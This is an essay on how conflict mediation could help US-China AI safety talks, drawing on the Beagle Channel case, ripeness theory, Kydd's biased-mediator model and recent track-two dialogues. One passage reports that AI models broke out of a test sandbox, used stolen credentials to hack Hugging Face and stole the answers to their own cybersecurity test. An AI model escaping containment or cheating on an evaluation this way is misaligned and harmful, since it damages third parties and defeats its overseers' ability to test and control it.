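# What professional conflict mediation offers international AI safety negotiations

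## What mediators do and who is talking about AI risk

In mediation, a third party accepted by all sides helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Governments have used mediators in disputes over borders, wars and hostages for more than a century, and mediation is now a profession with its own guidelines and specialist organisations. In AI safety negotiations, which are much newer, governments, companies and scientists try to agree on ways to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon, a system escaping its operators' control, or a military program malfunctioning in a way that looks to the other side like an attack. The United States and China resumed official talks on the subject in 2026 after a two-year gap, and that September the heads of two rival American AI companies asked the UN Security Council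 for shared rules. These parties distrust one another, and most of them fear that restraint will give someone else the lead. Mediators have long experience with roughly similar problems, though mostly in conflicts over land and weapons.

### From first contact to signature

The dispute between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel went through every stage of a mediation. Laudy reconstructed it in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, partly from interviews with the negotiators. Both countries claimed three barren islands at the southern tip of South America. Because the law of the sea had come to give coastal states rights up to 200 miles offshore, the islands would also bring rights to a large piece of the South Atlantic. An arbitration court gave the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina declared the ruling void, direct talks failed, and by December 1978 the Argentine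 military had reportedly set a date for an invasion. On 23 December Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré.

Samoré spent his first week asking each government separately what it wanted. He crossed the Andes four times in all and gave each capital about the same amount of time, even when he had little to discuss in one of them. He did not yet have authority to mediate and could only gather information and carry proposals.

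Next he needed consent, the sides' agreement to have a mediator at all. Chile wanted a mediation with no limits on its subject. Argentina wanted the court's ruling set aside first and a fixed list of topics. Samoré carried drafts back and forth and then started to write his own. On 8 January 1979 the two foreign ministers signed the Act of Montevideo, which asked the Vatican to mediate. That gave Samoré his mandate, meaning the agreed statement of what a mediator is there to do. The text also included a promise not to use force and to pull troops back. Samoré had added it himself, and he showed it to the delegations only when they arrived to sign. The Argentines deliberated for a long time and accepted. (A mediator with less standing than a papal envoy should probably not try this.)

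Talks opened in Rome that May. Under the ground rules, no concession would bind either side before a final treaty, the mediators would cut inflammatory language from each side's proposals before passing them on, and everything except joint announcements would stay secret. For the first months the delegations did not meet each other. Samoré questioned each one in private meetings, which mediators call caucuses, about the details of its position and where it might compromise. Joint sessions came later and stayed rare. Samoré took up navigation and fishing first and did not reach the islands until May 1980.

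Samoré then asked each side to propose a complete settlement and found them as far apart as ever. He wrote his own draft, which also failed. In December 1980 the Pope presented a proposal that left the islands to Chile and created a wide zone of shared ocean, most of it under Argentine jurisdiction. Chile accepted within a month, but Argentina never formally replied.

The talks then nearly stood still for three years, while the mediators mostly dealt with crises, including a round of tit-for-tat arrests that closed the border. Argentina's defeat by Britain in the Falklands War broke the deadlock by discrediting the ruling junta. An elected government took office in December 1983, and the two countries began direct talks that moved quickly. Both accepted a final Vatican proposal in June 1984. Argentina then held a referendum to secure approval at home, and the foreign ministers signed the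 treaty four days after the vote.

Every negotiator whom Laudy interviewed thought the countries would have gone to war without the Pope's intervention. The reported invasion plans make this credible, although people who took part in talks tend to think the talks mattered. The same negotiators generally did not credit any particular technique with changing the outcome, and key Argentines among them said that no settlement was possible under the junta. So the Vatican's large achievement, which took almost six years, was to stop a war and then keep two governments negotiating until politics in one of them changed.

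### Mediation and its neighbours

In the strict sense, negotiation means two sides dealing with each other directly, as Argentina and Chile tried in 1978. In arbitration, judges whom the sides have chosen give a binding ruling, but a country can still refuse to obey it. Argentina rejected the ruling of five International Court of Justice judges in the Beagle case, although both countries had promised in advance to obey. A mediator's proposal has no legal force. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 gave such proposals "exclusively the character of advice".

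Facilitation, the lightest form of mediation, means hosting, carrying messages and chairing without proposing terms. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on settling disputes between states uses an older term, "good offices", for nearly the same thing, and notes that good offices can be hard to distinguish from mediation. In 1962, a go-between in the dispute over West New Guinea was supposed to help the sides draft an agenda in secret, informal talks, but he came to see that he would have to work out the agreement itself there.

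A separate set of terms describes who takes part in talks. Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means unofficial talks between people without government office, often former officials and scientists. In track 1.5, serving officials join unofficial talks in a private capacity. A back channel consists of secret talks between authorised representatives, held alongside or instead of public ones. People often confuse back channels with track two because both tend to be quiet, but only back-channel envoys have the authority to commit a government.

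Some meetings fit none of these labels well. In July 1983 Santiago Benadava, one of Chile's main negotiators, was in The Hague on other business and met Julio Barberi, Argentina's ambassador there. They wrote a "nonpaper", a text with no official standing, under which Argentina would give up the islands and Chile would give up most of its claims at sea. Both men held office, so this was not track two. They seem to have taken the idea to their governments only afterwards, so it was not quite a back channel either. Their governments approved it as a basis for talks, and much of the final settlement came from it.

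The heads of AI companies are another awkward case. They hold no government office, so a meeting between two of them counts as unofficial. But unlike a retired general, either one could carry out what they had agreed, subject to antitrust law.

### The UN's principles

The closest thing to a professional standard is the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which rests on eight "fundamentals": preparedness, consent, impartiality, inclusivity, national ownership (the sides and their societies commit to the result as their own), international law, coordination among mediators, and good-quality peace agreements. The guidance is meant for wars, often civil wars, and some of it applies poorly to AI safety negotiations, but consent and impartiality apply well.

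In the United Nations account, parties seldom consent all at once. A party may agree to discuss one issue before it agrees to discuss the rest. It may signal agreement informally through a back channel, and it may withdraw later, especially if it splits internally. If some parties agree and others refuse, the mediator has to judge whether there is "sufficient consent" to begin, which depends partly on whether those left outside could wreck the process. This is a current problem for AI because two governments could agree on a rule that a large company, or a third country with capable models, does not want to follow.

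An impartial mediator treats the sides fairly and has no material interest in the outcome, but need not be neutral about everything. A UN mediator, for instance, is not allowed to endorse an amnesty for genocide and should tell the parties so. Similarly, a mediator could hold firm views about the danger of uncontrolled AI and still be impartial between the United States and China. An institute that depends on money from one AI company would have a harder time claiming impartiality between that company and its rivals.

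The United Nations also advises having one lead mediator, because parties with several forums to choose from will look for the one that suits them best. AI diplomacy is instead spread across many forums. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted a G7 summit, a UN dialogue of all 193 member states, two further UN-linked gatherings and a Chinese-led conference within about six weeks in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

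### The parties and what they want

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US aim in its May 2026 talks with China was to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September he also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The US government seems to want warning of incidents without limits on its own AI development.

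China's leader, Xi Jinping, speaks of keeping AI "always under human control". In its summary of the September summit, China also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Beijing also wants advanced chips, and Roytburg listed looser US export controls among Xi's top requests.

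China also wants to help write the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought a sweeping deal was unrealistic and preferred narrow topics, such as communication about incidents, partly because one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack. Neither scholar speaks for the government, but such scholars shape its internal debate.

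The AI companies disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Ways for governments to verify each other's commitments would follow, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. His company distributes openly available models, and OpenAI's models had hacked it that summer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei and Altman in an interview the same week. The other parties know that a slower race under demanding safety rules would also suit the richest firms, which could most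 easily afford to comply.

Many scientists want proof that AI can be controlled before it becomes more capable. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The panel has declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise its evidence. In a student research project, *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts, who trusted researchers and civil society groups most and companies least, but thought that researchers lacked the power to shape decisions. The survey records opinions, and not those of the officials who would negotiate, but it fairly describes the mediator's difficulty, which is that the people in control are not the ones with credibility.

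The last group is the institutes that convene the others. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a professional mediation organisation, has worked in China since 2008 and has brought Chinese and American experts together on topics including "rules of the road" for military AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington runs a long-standing dialogue with Tsinghua. These institutes say they want trust and practical ideas, but they presumably also want the next meeting to happen, and these aims can differ.

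### Where AI departs from a war or a nuclear standoff

Governments own the warheads they negotiate over in a nuclear standoff, but private firms build and hold the most capable AI models. A June 2026 US executive order only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. An American negotiator who promised a limit on training would be making a promise about models that private companies own.

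AI also changes while people negotiate about it, unlike the islands in the Beagle Channel dispute. According to the UN panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. Over a mediation as long as the Vatican's, that would mean at least ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but a mediator who plans to wait for better political conditions has to take it into account.

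The AI rivalry also has no front line where, as in 1978, each side could watch the other's troops mobilise. The UN panel put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent, but these shares are a poor guide to how well anyone uses the machines or how soon a rival could catch up. When Amodei announced a slowdown in September, he still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, so they find it very hard to act aggressively together.

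Anyone who carries messages between these parties has four questions to answer, as Samoré did. The first is who may know that talks exist and what people say in them. Samoré insisted on absolute secrecy, but parts of the Pope's proposal reached the Argentine press within a month. The second is who can disown an offer that goes wrong. The third is which topic comes first, when Washington wants to talk about terrorists and Beijing about chips. The fourth is what makes a promise believable if a government can reject a ruling it swore to obey, and if the promise would limit software on a private company's computers.

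## When rivals accept a go-between, and which one

Third parties mediated in only about 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite. Argentina and Chile accepted a mediator only when an invasion was reportedly close. The political scientist I. William Zartman thinks timing explains such cases. He argued in *Ripeness* (2000) that rivals often accept years-old proposals when their other options have run out.

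### The ripeness argument

Zartman assumes that governments weigh gains against losses. A government that expects to get what it wants on its own has little reason to compromise with an enemy, so it bargains seriously only when it loses that expectation. This happens in what he calls a mutually hurting stalemate, where neither side can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe makes that pain clearer, but Zartman does not consider one necessary.

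Besides feeling the pain of the conflict, each side must see a way out. It has to believe that a negotiated solution exists, and that the other side will look for it and answer a concession with one of its own. Neither side has to know yet what the solution is.

Both conditions are perceptions. Zartman counts leaders as stuck if they believe they are, even on flimsy evidence, but not if they fail to recognise it, however high the casualties. A mediator can therefore help to ripen a dispute by persuading leaders that their position is bad.

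Zartman's original version had a third condition, that each side have a valid spokesman, meaning a leader who can speak for it and make it keep an agreement. He later dropped this from the definition because it describes how a side is organised rather than what it perceives, but he still thinks productive talks need it. In the Beagle dispute, Argentina had no such leader until an elected government replaced the junta.

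Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from mediators. Chester Crocker, an American diplomat, spent most of the 1980s trying to get South African troops out of Namibia and Cuban troops out of Angola. He made little progress until fighting in southern Angola between November 1987 and the middle of 1988 ended in a draw. Álvaro de Soto, who mediated in El Salvador for the UN, dated his opening to a rebel offensive in November 1989. The rebels entered the capital but could not set off a popular uprising, and the country's elites saw that the army could not protect them. South Africa's own negotiations, which began in 1990, are more relevant to AI because the two sides were moved mainly by a catastrophe they foresaw, not by the casualties they had already suffered.

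### What is wrong with it

All of these accounts come from people who already knew the outcome. Several critics call the theory a tautology, because analysts declare a moment ripe once talks have succeeded. Zartman answers that researchers can look for the stalemate and the way out independently of the result, for example in what leaders say about their prospects. That is fair in principle, but he concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come, and experienced people misjudge at the time whether a moment is ripe. James Baker, then US Secretary of State, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and concluded that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough danger for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later brokered the Bosnian peace, called this "a crucial misreading".

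Pain can also make a party more determined to resist. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, Washington assumed that pressure would make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders took it as proof that the United States had not repented, and therefore as a reason to hold out. Zartman accepts that parties with a strong sense of mission often react this way. American controls on chip exports to China might have the same effect, at least on those in Beijing who see self-reliance as a national cause.

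The two conditions can also interfere with each other. Görzig and Hofmann (2016), in *The Hurting Way Out*, argue that a generous offer keeps some factions of a party from reaching the stalemate when the others do. For instance, if Washington relaxed its chip controls to get China to agree to limits on AI, the Chinese companies and officials who most want to race would have less reason to accept those limits.

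Zartman himself states the problem that is worst for AI. If rivals negotiate only when they are hurting, prevention is unpromising, and the way to make a dispute ready for negotiation is to let it get worse. That is a grim recommendation when the feared event is an AI system that nobody can control. Zartman looked for an alternative in the "mutually enticing opportunity", where an attractive agreement draws the parties in without a stalemate, but he found few real examples.

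### Is the AI race ripe?

The leader in the AI race does not seem to be in pain. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US and Chinese governments could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (CNBC, *China Economy*, 2026). He did not think there would be any talks if China led (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

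Bessent's view is close to the opposite of Zartman's. Zartman thinks a conflict becomes ripe for negotiation as the stronger side weakens and the weaker side gains strength, until they are roughly equal. Bessent thinks the talks depend on the American lead. If both are right about their own subjects, the AI race would become ripe for negotiation just when Washington was most afraid of losing it, and that fear might well lead it to speed up instead of negotiating.

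There is little sign of a way out either, at least on slowing down. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Trump administration flatly rejected the American industry's calls for a slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry also pushed back against those calls and warned against "fear-mongering".

Yet the two governments are talking. They announced a protocol on best practices in May and agreed in September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Zartman could reply that talks without a stalemate are not serious, since governments also negotiate to gain time or please outsiders, but that makes the theory rather hard to refute. A simpler explanation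 is that none of these measures requires either government to give up on winning. Ripeness probably matters for limits on AI development, where one side has to forgo something it thinks it could get, but much less for warnings.

Trump and Xi may be better able to deliver on an agreement than they look. They met at summits in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, so each side has a spokesman. The doubt on the American side is whether the government can control private companies, but it has shown that it can stop a release. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay and split up the launch of another, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Nobody has yet tested whether Washington could stop a training run in the same way.

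### Can shared danger replace a stalemate?

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a second model still in research had broken out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's production systems and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

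That delay should worry governments. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have seen an intrusion coming from the United States, and Washington could not have explained it because the company responsible did not yet know about it. Neither government can remove this danger alone, however secure its own companies are.

The breach frightened people in the industry, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help build the means to slow AI development. It may also have helped move the two governments toward cooperation, but the evidence is thin. They had begun to talk in May, before the breach, and Bessent said then that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch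 them. In early September, weeks after the breach, Bessent still put winning first. About a week later he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", and the summit agreement on incident alerts followed.

Shared danger differs from a stalemate because it brings fear without deadlock. Zartman describes ripening as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, so both compete. In chicken, two drivers steer at each other, and a collision is the worst result for both. People who think an unchecked race will end in loss of control already see a game of chicken. Bessent's remarks describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the worst outcome is to hold back while the other side wins. A few more incidents like the one in July might change his mind.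 Even then, drivers in a game of chicken sometimes hold their course and hope the other will swerve.

The psychologist Dean Pruitt's extension of ripeness, which Zartman reviews, fits better. Pruitt added mutual dependence as a motive, meaning that neither side can reach its goal without the other. Zartman noted that nobody had yet tested this addition. Neither Washington nor Beijing can keep dangerous models from terrorists if the other's models leak, and neither can rule out a false alarm by itself. So shared vulnerability can probably replace stalemate on problems like these, such as incident alerts or the theft of models. For limits on training, that vulnerability would have to be much more frightening than anything that happened in 2026.

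Crocker did not think that mediators should give up on a dispute because it was not yet ripe. He advised them to stay available, offer fresh ideas without getting stuck in details, and become the channel that both sides would use if they changed their minds.

### Mediators with and without power

Some mediators try to change the parties' incentives rather than wait for them to change. Zartman and his colleague Saadia Touval call this manipulation and distinguish it from carrying messages and drafting proposals. Henry Kissinger used American aid to make a deal between Egypt and Israel worth more to both. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO's bombing of Serb positions helped create the stalemate that led to peace talks. Manipulation requires a third party with money or military force, and using either may make that party less acceptable as a mediator.

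No outside power can use military force or money to push the United States and China, the two largest economies, into a stalemate. Mediators between them will therefore have to be weak ones, as Norway was when it hosted secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians near Oslo. A government might, however, be able to push its own AI companies into a stalemate by offering contracts or threatening regulation.

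Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a weak mediator does not need to be neutral for one of its main tasks. Mediation scholars used to think it did. They reasoned that a powerful mediator might be able to favour one side, because both sides want what it can give them, but that a mediator with only words to offer needs everyone's trust.

### Kydd's case for a biased mediator

The mediator's task is to persuade one side to make a concession by warning that the other side will otherwise fight. In Kydd's model, side 1 holds something that side 2 may be willing to fight for. Side 1 makes an offer, and side 2 accepts it or goes to war. Side 2 knows how much a war would hurt it, but side 1 has to guess, and if it offers too little, the two sides end up in a war that better information would have prevented. The mediator has information about side 2 that is right more often than not,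 and tells side 1 whether side 2 is tough or weak.

A mediator who wants only to avoid war, and does not care how the prize is divided, will always say that side 2 is tough, whether or not it is. Side 1 will offer more if it believes side 2 is tough than if it believes side 2 is weak, and a larger offer makes war less likely. Side 1 can work out that the mediator would say this either way, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

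Kydd's illustrative numbers show why most people who cared only about peace would lie if they were the mediator. Side 1 holds 60 per cent of the prize. It would expect to get 40 per cent by fighting, minus losses worth 30 per cent. There is an even chance that side 2 would rather fight than leave things as they are, and the mediator's information is right six times out of ten. Suppose the mediator learns that side 2 is probably weak. By Kydd's formulas, if the mediator reports this and side 1 believes it, side 1 will insist on keeping 50 per cent of the prize, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. If the mediator lies, side 1 will settle for about 42 per cent, and the chance of war falls to about 3 per cent.

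A mediator who also wants side 1 to do well has a reason to be honest, because a false alarm would make side 1 give something away for nothing. Side 1 can therefore believe this mediator's warning that side 2 will fight. The less the mediator minds a war, the less bias is needed. With the same numbers, a mediator who minds war as much as side 1 does must value side 1's share at least 78 per cent as much as side 1 itself does, which makes the mediator nearly an ally. But if the mediator's bias exceeds about 138 per cent in this example, the mediator would hide a real danger to stop side 1 from conceding anything.

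Kydd illustrates this with two warnings about threats he considers real. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." Haig admitted that he sympathized with Britain, so he would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Russia was Serbia's friend and had no reason to exaggerate on NATO's behalf. However, Kydd cites Andrew Stigler, who doubted both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the invasion threat mattered.

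The statistical tests give the argument some support, mostly indirect. Patrick Regan found that civil conflicts lasted longer when outsiders intervened neutrally than when they took a side. Christopher Gelpi studied crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a country challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied with the mediator. Kydd's model predicts this, since a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from its own friend. But as Kydd concedes, many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which could have used aid and threats to pressure their allies. Regan's interventions were not all attempts to mediate. Studies by William Dixon and Barbara Walter, which Kydd also cites, found that mediation is associated with less escalation and more successful bargaining, but these findings don't distinguish biased mediators from neutral ones. Mediators also choose which disputes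 to enter, which creates a selection problem. None of these studies measured whether anyone believed a mediator's warning, which is the subject of Kydd's model.

Mediators may not need to be biased to be believed. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because a free press is more likely to expose them.

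Kydd's argument implies that many of the people who want to mediate on AI will struggle to be believed. An institute whose only aim is to slow the race has an incentive to tell Washington that Beijing is about to walk out, and to tell Beijing the same about Washington, and both governments know this. China's complaint about "fear-mongering" is roughly the reaction Kydd would predict. Beijing will take a warning about American intentions more seriously if it comes from a Chinese scholar who wants China to do well. By the same reasoning, an investor who profits from fast progress and still advises caution is more believable than a safety campaigner.

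Such mediators are hard to find because they must be close to one side and know something new about the other. Haig understood British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, and the Argentines ignored him for the same reason. However, this argument applies only to warnings about the other side's resolve. A host who books the rooms, draws up the agenda and keeps quiet about both doesn't need anyone to believe such warnings, but still needs to be impartial in the United Nations' sense.

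### The Shaikh Group in Geneva

The best-known case of professional mediators working on AI became public in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and other conflict regions, had brought American AI companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere took part, as did Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which were building China's own models, did not attend.

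The group discussed the risks of fast-improving AI and more money for safety research. It also discussed policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, held that July, and with the AI safety summit that Britain was to host in November. Participants described the long-term goal as a scientific path to building more advanced systems safely. One said that no international standards were possible without agreement between these parties, and that if they agreed, others would be easier to bring in.

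The governments had at least not objected to the meetings. A negotiator who was present told the *Financial Times* that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the report. The *Financial Times* had learned of the meetings from several people with knowledge of them. When it asked for comment, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. Exposure did little visible harm, perhaps because the governments already knew and nobody had made an offer that could embarrass them.

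The American participants could change how their own companies worked but could not speak for their government, while the Chinese experts could advise their government but did not run companies that trained leading models. As a result, neither side could match the other's promises with similar ones. This was fine for a first meeting about risks and research, and may even have helped, since companies are freer to talk to academics than to competitors, but it would not work for bargaining. The organisers did show that a mediator needs no background in AI to convene such a group, provided that the participants have one.

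### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) went further in its work on military AI, producing a draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. Over two years, it brought together Chinese, American and other experts, in person and online, to see whether they could agree on principles and limits for weapons and related systems with significant AI components.

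HD chose academics and former officials who understood the subject but could not make commitments on anyone's behalf. They had experience in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. An international delegation from Europe and Latin America joined the two national groups, so the meetings were not purely a contest between two sides. Some participants had also taken part in UN discussions of autonomous weapons, where delegates mostly defend public positions, and HD wanted to find out whether the experts would have more in common in private. HD also wanted to move quickly, reasoning that limits will no longer be practical once armed forces commonly use autonomous weapons.

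The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a note on the draft's release, reports that "security-conscious experts" agreed that *considering* restrictions like those in the code could make military AI safer and accidental use or escalation less likely. This falls short of agreement on the restrictions themselves. Because these experts already worried about security, their agreement is also a weaker test than persuading a general who does not.

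From 2024 to 2025 HD also held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts, together with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. They first sorted the risks into categories and then worked through two scenarios. In one, a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no agreed way of talking to each other about it. In the other, AI-enabled weapons cause unintended harm in a land war, and the experts had to consider how to divide the blame among the algorithm, its operator and the officials who approved its use.

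Such scenarios let people discuss a failure without accusing anyone of causing it, and they led fairly directly to proposals. The experts wanted to begin with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, while reducing misunderstandings about each other's technical approaches. Countries would then exchange information so that they could warn each other of incidents in time. The experts also suggested slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgement.

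The summary acknowledges that the two sides had different priorities on certain issues, and that companies now develop much of the technology, which weakens governments' control over it. CISS and HD recommended inviting officials from defence and foreign ministries as observers in future, which suggests that few had attended. The United States did not take part. Europe and China have less to fear from each other's military AI than China and the United States do, which made agreement easier.

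CISS is an interesting partner in light of Kydd's argument. It does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, including the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so it can't serve as a neutral party, but Beijing might believe what it reports. HD can host the talks impartially, and CISS can tell Chinese officials what the foreign participants seem to be serious about. For talks with the United States, an American institution would have to do the same job as CISS in Washington.

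CISS and Brookings have held a dialogue on AI and national security without a mediator since October 2019, and had completed 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). They met online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries, with fairly steady teams on both sides, and the talks continued after a change of American president. Experts who already know each other may need a venue more than a go-between. A mediator becomes more useful when the parties have no such history, or when they stop speaking.

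### Who could host

A host for AI talks has to be acceptable to both sides and understand the technology well enough to notice when somebody is bluffing. It also needs funding from someone other than the parties and as little stake in the AI industry as possible. None of the usual candidates does well on all of these.

Switzerland is the obvious choice. Geneva hosted the Shaikh Group's meetings and the first official US-China talks on AI in May 2024, and HD is based there under Swiss law. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union and trains no leading models. However, its mediation organisations are weak on technical knowledge. HD reports that it has more than 300 staff and has mediated in over 80 per cent of the world's violent conflicts, but those conflicts do not involve checking what happens in a data centre. A Swiss host could fix this by borrowing engineers from the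 country's universities.

Singapore would bring AI expertise to the role of go-between. It has its own AI safety institute, and in 2025 it brought researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere together to agree on priorities for safety research. It gets on with both the American and Chinese governments, and it hosted Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018. But it is also a hub for the chip trade, and American officials have looked into whether restricted chips reach China through it. Singapore would therefore have a stake in any talks about export controls, though this would matter less in talks about AI incidents.

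The Gulf states have plenty of experience and money. Qatar hosted the talks between the United States and the Taliban, for example. But they fail any ordinary test of impartiality, because Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and the region is buying American chips to build large data centres of its own. Kydd's reasoning suggests they could still be useful in one way, since a Gulf fund that told an AI company to slow down would be arguing against its own investment. They would still have too many interests of their own to host talks between Washington and Beijing.

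The United Nations has the widest membership and some relevant expertise. Its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is developing a framework for how companies should behave when they work on military AI (*Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*). But Trump's hostility to global control of AI makes the UN a hard choice for the United States to accept as a go-between. Large gatherings have not suited either power. At an international summit on military AI, China's representative argued for keeping weapons under human control, but neither China nor the United States joined the closing declaration, as Geopolitechs reported in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The UN would be more useful for spreading a rule that the two countries had already accepted elsewhere.

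Scientific academies have the best technical knowledge, and scientists on both sides tend to respect each other's work. But the academies are less independent than they look, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body and many leading American researchers work for AI companies or own shares in them. An academy could run a joint technical group under another host, with members who declare these interests.

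Funding is the easiest test to get wrong. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* lists the sponsors of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as the Berggruen Institute (which also publishes Noema), the Minderoo Foundation and the two organisers. No AI company is on the list, which is a good sign, though foundations have their own views and can lose interest after a few years. A small group of governments paying modest sums into a common fund would probably be safer than one large donor. The usual arrangement would then be something like HD convening talks in Geneva or Singapore, with technical staff on loan and institutions close to each government passing the warnings back to it.

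## Confidentiality and what it costs

The host and the parties have to agree on whether outsiders may learn that the talks exist, who attends, what people say and who says it. Negotiators can keep any one of these secret and disclose the others, and each has its own rule.

### Four things to hide

In secret talks, the parties hide that they are meeting. Governments do this when contact with an enemy would lose them support at home before it had produced anything. It is the hardest kind of confidentiality to keep, because pilots and hotel staff notice things, and an official whom a journalist asks directly has to refuse to answer or lie.

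With a closed list, the public may know about the meeting but not who is there. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), weighs this option for organisers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. A closed list protects participants whose critics might accuse them of helping an adversary, and it stops one controversial guest from discrediting the rest. But anonymous participants get no credit for working on safety, and few people notice a statement from unnamed experts. One compromise is to publish some of the names and admit that there are others. The paper does not consider it feasible or desirable to hide the list from governments. The Shaikh Group's experience supports this view, since officials already knew about its meetings and their exposure did no harm.

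Sealing the record of a negotiation keeps what people say secret, as in the Beagle Channel talks, where only joint announcements were public. Sealed records tend to become public with time. President Nixon's taping system recorded about 100 conversations on nuclear arms talks between February and May 1971, and anyone can now read transcripts of many of them. A delay of decades is long enough for most political secrets, but a method for making a pathogen would still be dangerous after that time.

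Under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London research institute, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. The Rule doesn't keep the information itself secret, though people often think it does. A scholar can publish it in a newspaper the next morning, or put it in a memo to a ministry, as long as nobody is identified. Chatham House holds some events "off the record" when it considers the Rule too weak. If only four AI companies attend a meeting, readers could probably guess the speaker even without a name.

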